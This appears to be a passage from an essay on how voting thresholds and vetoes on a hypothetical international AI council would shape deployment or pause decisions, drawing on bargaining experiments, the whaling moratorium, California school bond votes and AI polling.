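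Kagel and colleagues studied committees that divide money once. In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) had the same three members divide money repeatedly, with each agreement becoming the status quo for the next round. They divide 60 tokens, and the computer draws the starting division at random. In each round, the members vote on one member's proposal, which passes if the veto holder and at least one other member support it. Otherwise, everyone receives the same amount as in the previous round. The game ends after a random number of rounds.

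Suppose the veto holder starts with 20 tokens, Ann with 30 and Ben with 10. The veto holder proposes 40 for herself, nothing for Ann and 20 for Ben. Ben doubles his tokens by agreeing, so the proposal passes. Ann now has nothing and needs the veto holder's vote to get anything back. She offers the veto holder 45, keeps 15 and leaves Ben with nothing. Next, the veto holder can offer Ben 10 and take 50. In each round the veto holder gains, and either Ann or Ben gains at the other's expense.

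The participants behaved much like this. The veto holder's average share rose over the rounds, and once the veto holder had most of the tokens, the division did not reverse. The share rose more slowly in more patient committees, where later rounds counted for more and members had more reason to worry about weakening their future position.

| Result | Less patient committees | More patient committees |
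|---|---|---|
| Veto holder's average gain when her own proposal passed | 12.8 tokens | 7.7 tokens |
| Veto holder's average gain when another member's proposal passed | 6.8 tokens | 3.9 tokens |
| Chance that a division giving everyone a substantial share lasted another round | 55% | 80% |

In the less patient committees, each successful proposal by the veto holder added about a fifth of all the money to her share. Other members' successful proposals also added to her share, by about a ninth of the money each, because none could pass without her vote.

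The veto holder does not have to end up with everything. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, a theoretical study of a similar game, shows that the other two members can protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares. Ann and Ben would each have to refuse every offer that would reduce the other's share. This fits Nunnari's finding that shared divisions lasted longer in patient committees, although the veto holder's share grew in those committees too.

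Nunnari's theory also suggests a remedy, which is to let only the members without a veto make proposals. The veto holder then cannot improve on her starting share. Letting her propose less often only slows her gains. For an AI treaty, the right to put a proposal to the vote may therefore matter as much as the threshold. Forethought's project, in which the United States could block major decisions alone, resembles Nunnari's committee more closely than the eleven-member council does. The council gives nobody a permanent veto, but four governments that always voted together would have one in practice.

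The critics of unanimity argued that a veto protects people who already benefit. In Nunnari's experiment the veto did more than that, because the holder's share grew whatever the starting division. But the experiment is not direct evidence against unanimity, because only one member had a veto. If Ann had also had one, she would have blocked the first proposal and kept her 30 tokens. The results are strongest as evidence against giving vetoes to only some members.

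The critics' charge applies better to unanimity when some members would do better than others if talks failed. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, calculate that under unanimity, the more a member would receive without an agreement, the more she can expect from bargaining. Suppose three members are dividing 60 tokens, and one would get 15 if talks failed while the others would get nothing. Under unanimity, the others must offer her at least 15. If two votes are enough, they can divide everything between themselves. A country with a strong AI industry, which expects to do well without a treaty, could similarly demand more for signing one.

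In all these games, members divide money however they like. A single AI system is either on or off, so a member cannot gradually turn a veto over it into a larger share. But an AI treaty might also divide computing allowances, chip supplies and access to existing systems. A government could use its veto over deployment to bargain for more of these, and the results about growing shares apply best to such bargaining.

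### When members share the danger

In the experiments described so far, participants know what each outcome is worth to them. The Nuremberg participants should have ignored the odds of harm, but those odds could properly affect the threshold when members of a council face a common danger.

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compared two ways for a group to pool what its members know. Under unanimity, every vote against a proposal blocks it. Under majority rule with a veto, a member can either vote no without blocking the proposal or veto it. Majority rule with a veto did better in the laboratory. On an AI council, it would let a government with slight doubts about a system vote against it and save the veto for strong evidence of danger.

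A veto helps here because it can convey information, whereas in Nunnari's game it is a way to get more money. A government might veto for either purpose, and the other governments might not know which. They could ask for evidence, but the vetoing government might have good reasons to keep intelligence about a dangerous system secret, or it might use secrecy as an excuse.

An experiment closer to the AI dispute would give each participant a private clue about whether a shared investment was safe. An unsafe investment would wipe out everyone's earnings and end the game, while each round of waiting would slightly reduce earnings but provide more clues. Researchers could then see whether people set a higher threshold for investing than for waiting, and whether they invested once the clues suggested it was safe. The results would still come from volunteers with little to lose; in Nuremberg, the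 worst outcome was going home with €3 instead of €15.

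## What recorded votes and opinion polls show

The volunteers in these experiments risked a few euros, much less than governments and voters risk in real decisions. In two well-documented cases, votes on the worldwide ban on commercial whaling and on borrowing for school buildings in California, the side with fewer votes won because of the threshold.

### A moratorium that outlived its majority

Governments set catch limits for whales through the International Whaling Commission (IWC), under a 1946 treaty. Changing those limits takes three quarters of the votes, not counting abstentions. The commission's moratorium on commercial whaling is one of the closest precedents for an AI pause, because governments voted to halt a profitable activity worldwide.

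A UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling in 1972, by 52 votes to none, but the International Whaling Commission (IWC) took another ten years to pass a moratorium. Similar proposals at the IWC in 1972 and the next two years all fell short of the required 75 per cent, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. If more than half the voters supported any of those proposals, the moratorium would have started years sooner under a simple majority rule.

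The commission finally adopted the moratorium in July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, according to the record of a House hearing held soon afterwards (U.S. Congress, 1982). The 25 votes were 78 per cent of those cast. If two of the abstaining governments had voted against the moratorium, it would have failed with 25 votes out of 34.

All seven votes against the whaling ban came from countries with whaling industries. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* lists eight such countries, of which only Spain voted for the ban. The other 24 supporters had no whaling industry. A vote on AI could similarly divide countries that have large AI companies from most others.

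By 2006 the balance had changed, and at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis 33 governments voted for a declaration criticising the moratorium, 32 voted against, and China abstained. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, and The Independent both give this count. The declaration, published as the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2006-1* (2006), describes the moratorium as a temporary measure that was "no longer necessary". It also objects that the commission had adopted the moratorium without advice from its Scientific Committee that whale stocks required one.

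The declaration needed only a simple majority because it was not binding. Lifting the moratorium would have taken 49 of the 65 votes, 16 more than the declaration received. The moratorium stayed in force because, according to the Australian Parliament, it continues each year unless three quarters of the votes are for lifting it.

The three-quarters rule therefore helped the whaling countries first and their opponents later. Nine of 32 votes would have been enough to block the moratorium in 1982, and 17 of 65 would have been enough to keep it in 2006. The rule protects the status quo rather than a named option, and it passes Rappaport and McGinnis's test of symmetry because adopting the moratorium took the same share of votes as lifting it. Under thresholds proportional to the eleven-member council's, adopting the moratorium in 1982 would have taken 18 of 32 votes instead of 24, but lifting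 it in 2006 would still have taken 48 of 65.

| IWC vote | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the moratorium, 1982 | 25 | 7 | 78% |
| Declare it no longer necessary, 2006 | 33 | 32 | 51% |
| Allow commercial whaling again, 2018 | 27 | 41 | 40% |
| Reaffirm the moratorium, Lima meeting | 37 | 12 | 76% |

The 2006 majority did not last. In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have reopened commercial whaling, and it lost by 27 votes to 41 with two abstentions, as One Green Planet reported. Japan has since left the commission. At a later meeting in Lima, 37 governments backed a resolution supporting the moratorium and 12 opposed it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. A proposal at the same meeting to create a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which also needed three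 quarters of the vote, narrowly failed, so the rule still makes it harder to add protections as well as to remove them.

Under a simple-majority rule, the whaling moratorium might have ended in 2006 and returned a few years later. Whalers could have killed more whales during those years, but another vote could have stopped them. If an AI council lifted a pause and a developer published a model's weights before the council restored it, the new vote could not recall the weights.

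Supporting a declaration with no legal effect had few consequences for the 33 governments, so it is far from certain that they would have voted to resume whaling. The Independent attributed the majority to a ten-year Japanese campaign to win the votes of small African and Caribbean countries with aid worth millions of dollars. If that is right, the vote partly reflected Japan's spending, and the three-quarters rule kept a purchased majority from changing the limits. But the rule also makes obstruction easy, since a country that wanted to keep the limits needed only 17 votes, while one that wanted to change them needed 49. Both sides would also have recruited members differently if a simple majority could have settled the matter, so nobody can work out the result under that rule just by recounting the votes.

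The moratorium's effect on whaling is uncertain too. Whaling was already declining by the 1970s, because hunters had depleted the whale populations and consumers' tastes had changed, and some fleets had stopped before the ban (Mongabay, 2026). Only Japan, Norway and Iceland have hunted commercially since the late 1980s. All three voted against the moratorium in 1982, and the commission cannot make them comply. Australia won a case against Japan's Antarctic whaling programme in 2014, but at the International Court of Justice, which is separate from the commission.

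The voting threshold kept the whaling moratorium legally in force for forty years, but it could not secure the cooperation of the countries that most wanted to hunt. An AI pause would face a harder version of this problem. If three countries kept training frontier AI systems, they might force the others to resume and might endanger the whole world, whereas three countries that keep hunting whales do neither.

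### School bonds that fell between two thresholds

California's school districts pay for buildings by selling bonds, which local voters must approve and property owners repay through their taxes. Until 2000 a bond needed two thirds of the votes, the equivalent of eight of eleven on the imaginary council, so just over a third could block it.

Education Week (2000) reported that of 776 local school bond elections since 1986, a majority of voters rejected the bond in only 6 per cent. In another 40 per cent, more than half the voters supported the bond but it failed because it fell short of the required two thirds. So about seven in eight of the failed bonds had majority support.

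In March 2000, California voters rejected Proposition 26, which would have let a simple majority approve school bonds, even though its supporters spent $22 million and its opponents $1.4 million. Kris Vosburgh of the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, which campaigned against it, said voters wanted a bar high enough to make officials explain why they needed the money. In November, voters approved a smaller change, Proposition 39, which lowered the threshold to 55 per cent for many school bonds. The equivalent change on the council would be from eight votes to seven.

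The California Local Government Finance Almanac's *Local Super-Majority Voting Rules and Results* (2014) counts 654 bond measures under the new threshold between 2001 and November 2013. Of these, 120 failed and 534 passed, 310 of them with less than two thirds of the vote.

| Result | Two thirds needed, 1986 to early 2000 | 55 per cent needed, 2001 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bond elections | 776 | 654 |
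| Passed | 54% | 82% |
| Reached two thirds | 54% | 34% |
| Fell short of two thirds but had a majority (before) or 55 per cent (after) | 40% | 47% |
| Received less than half (before) or less than 55 per cent (after) | 6% | 18% |

PPIC, a policy research institute in California, concludes that the lower threshold led to more successful measures. It probably made the difference for fewer than the 310 bonds that passed with less than two thirds of the vote, which were nearly half of all those proposed. The share of bonds reaching two thirds fell from 54 per cent before the change to 34 per cent afterwards. If districts had kept proposing the same bonds to equally willing voters, that share should have stayed about the same.

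One explanation is that districts changed what they proposed. A school board that expected 60 per cent support had little reason to hold an election under the old rule, but could expect to win under the new one. A board that might once have cut its plans to reach two thirds could now ask for more money or campaign less. Some of the 310 bonds would probably have passed under the old rule if boards had asked for less or campaigned harder. For reasons unrelated to the threshold, voters may also have become less willing to borrow.

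Proposition 39 also attached conditions to the 55 per cent rule. To use it, a district has to list the projects it will pay for, commission annual audits of its spending and performance, and keep the expected tax rate below a limit, such as $60 a year per $100,000 of property value in districts that cover all grades. These safeguards may have reassured some voters and so caused part of the rise in pass rates.

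Pass rates have also varied widely under the same threshold. In March 2002, 52 bonds passed and 10 failed, most of them under the new rule (Richard 2002, *New Law, Civic Spirit Bolster California Bond Measures*). On one later ballot, 164 of 178 passed (Center for Jobs and the Economy), but in March 2020 only 43 of 119 did (Local News Matters 2020). General local taxes in California need only a simple majority, yet 69 per cent of them passed, compared with 82 per cent of the school bonds that needed 55 per cent (Almanac). The content and timing of a proposal can matter more than a few percentage points in the threshold.

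These figures don't measure whether the extra bonds were good value. Duwayne Brooks, who directed school facilities for the state, told the California Planning & Development Report that the new rule meant more schools got built. Critics at the California Policy Center (2015) object that financial and construction firms fund the campaigns for bonds and profit when they pass. Rappaport makes a similar complaint about special interests. Someone who accepts it could think many of the 310 bonds should have been rejected, though parents in overcrowded schools might be more troubled that 40 per cent of bonds failed before 2000.

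AI developers would probably adapt to a threshold much as school boards did. If deployment took eight votes, a developer with six or seven likely supporters might run more safety tests or restrict the system's use to win over the remaining governments. If it took six, the developer could submit the system unchanged. A higher threshold could therefore improve systems without blocking any. It could also discourage developers from proposing useful systems that had only six or seven supporters, and the council's voting record would show neither effect.

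### What the public would vote for

The bonds that received between half and two thirds of the vote are the real-world equivalent of the council's seven-to-four votes. Opinion polls give a rough idea of whether many votes on AI would fall in that range if the public were voting.

In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the polling company Verasight reports on a survey of 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025. Verasight told respondents that some experts wanted a "temporary pause" in the development of AI that does most tasks better than people, until governments had adopted tougher rules. Of those who answered, 67 per cent were in favour and 16 per cent against. Mentioning only experts who wanted a pause may have raised support a little.

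Organisations that campaign on AI have found similar numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants strict limits on advanced AI, sponsored a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Sanders's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, with majority support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Because the question combined a pause with a permanent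 ban, the results don't show how many people wanted only one of them.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. Most of those who chose the ban over no regulation apparently wanted safeguards and would accept further development with them.

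The table converts these answers into votes on the eleven-member council, leaving out people who were unsure.

| Poll | Choice | For pause or ban | For the alternative | The same split among eleven members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | Temporary pause, or none | 67% | 16% | 9 to 2 for pausing |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | Pause and superintelligence ban, or neither | 68% | 25% | 8 to 3 for pausing |
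| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 9 to 2 for pausing |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 8 to 3 for proceeding |

The unequal threshold would not change the result of any of these votes. The first three would produce a pause under both simple majority and the council's rule. The fourth would allow development to continue under both, since eight votes are enough to deploy. The two rules give different results on a new system only when six or seven members want it. In an electorate of millions, they would differ when support was between just over half and just under 73 per cent of the votes.

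If the choice is between a pause and no regulation, the American public would choose a pause even under a simple majority rule. A higher threshold for deployment would begin to matter only if support for deployment rose from two or three people in eleven to six or seven. It would then block a new majority, as the three-quarters rule did at the IWC in 2006. Supporters of a pause who trust these polls would lose little at first by accepting a simple majority in a public vote. If they still wanted a higher threshold, their reason would have to be that later majorities might be mistaken.

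The wording of the question affects these results more than changing the threshold by a few votes would. Whoever decides whether the alternative to a pause is no rules or mandatory standards largely decides which side wins. The AI Policy Institute found the same effect with local data centres. A ban on them had 57 per cent support when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38 per cent when the alternative included safeguards. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a view they could not express in a vote between deploying and pausing.

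Polls about the speed of AI development are consistent with that position. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February 2026, while 19 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent too slow. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported 64 per cent from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. Neither question was about a pause, and some of the people who think AI is moving too fast would presumably be content with a waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes.

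In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 per cent also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Of all the questions in these polls, this one comes closest to the burden of proof, and the responses favour putting it on developers. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, so the true figure may be lower, but only 8 per cent disagreed.

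### How opinion might change

The difference between age groups is the clearest sign that American opinion could move towards deployment. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 per cent of likely voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. Support for deployment will rise as today's young adults replace older voters if they keep their current views, but it may not if people become more cautious with age.

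British opinion has recently moved the other way. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that 29 per cent of Britons were excited by products and services that use AI, down 8 points from a year earlier, and 62 per cent were nervous about them. Across the 32 countries surveyed, an average of 51 per cent were excited and 50 per cent nervous (people could be both). Worldwide support for a pause is therefore probably lower than American polls suggest, although Ipsos asked about everyday products, not advanced AI or a treaty.

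Worry about AI doesn't always lead people to support a ban. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) describes a British survey in which only 21 per cent thought creating superintelligence was a good idea. Yet a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the survey that more people opposed than supported. The survey is two years old, and a ban on all new research goes much further than a pause on the most powerful systems. Still, the result suggests that people who fear superintelligence may not support every kind of pause.

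### The people who would actually vote

Governments would cast the votes on an AI council, and they don't always share their citizens' views. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Yet 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes potential Democratic presidential candidates who were also reluctant to back a moratorium, although some of them took a hard line on data centres.

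Suppose seven of the council's eleven governments favoured deploying a system, while majorities of the public in most of the eleven countries wanted a pause. A simple majority rule would allow deployment. The eight-vote rule would block it, so a minority of governments would prevail, but most citizens would get what they wanted. A treaty's supporters could therefore defend an unequal threshold as a correction for governments that favour deployment more than their citizens do.

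This defence needs evidence from every member country, and American polls cover only one. It also requires that citizens want a pause even when mandatory standards are on offer, and the AI Policy Institute's respondents did not. Citizens who want caution at home may also be less keen on international rules. In the same survey, 55 per cent supported coordinating AI standards with allies and 26 per cent opposed it, a smaller majority than any form of federal oversight received. Coordinating with allies is also a much smaller step than letting an international council decide.

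If companies made the decision, shareholders might vote instead of governments, usually with one vote per share. Shareholders would gain directly from a successful deployment, while most of the people exposed to a catastrophe would have no vote. The gap between voters and the public would probably be wider than on a council of governments, and the case for correcting it would be stronger. But a higher threshold for deployment would still leave the decision with the company's owners, so giving outsiders some of the votes would address the problem more directly.

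A fixed threshold is a crude way to correct for unrepresentative voters, because it stays the same when those voters change. If elections brought in governments that shared the public's caution, a six-vote rule would be enough to keep dangerous systems off, and the eight-vote rule would start to block systems that both the governments and their citizens wanted.
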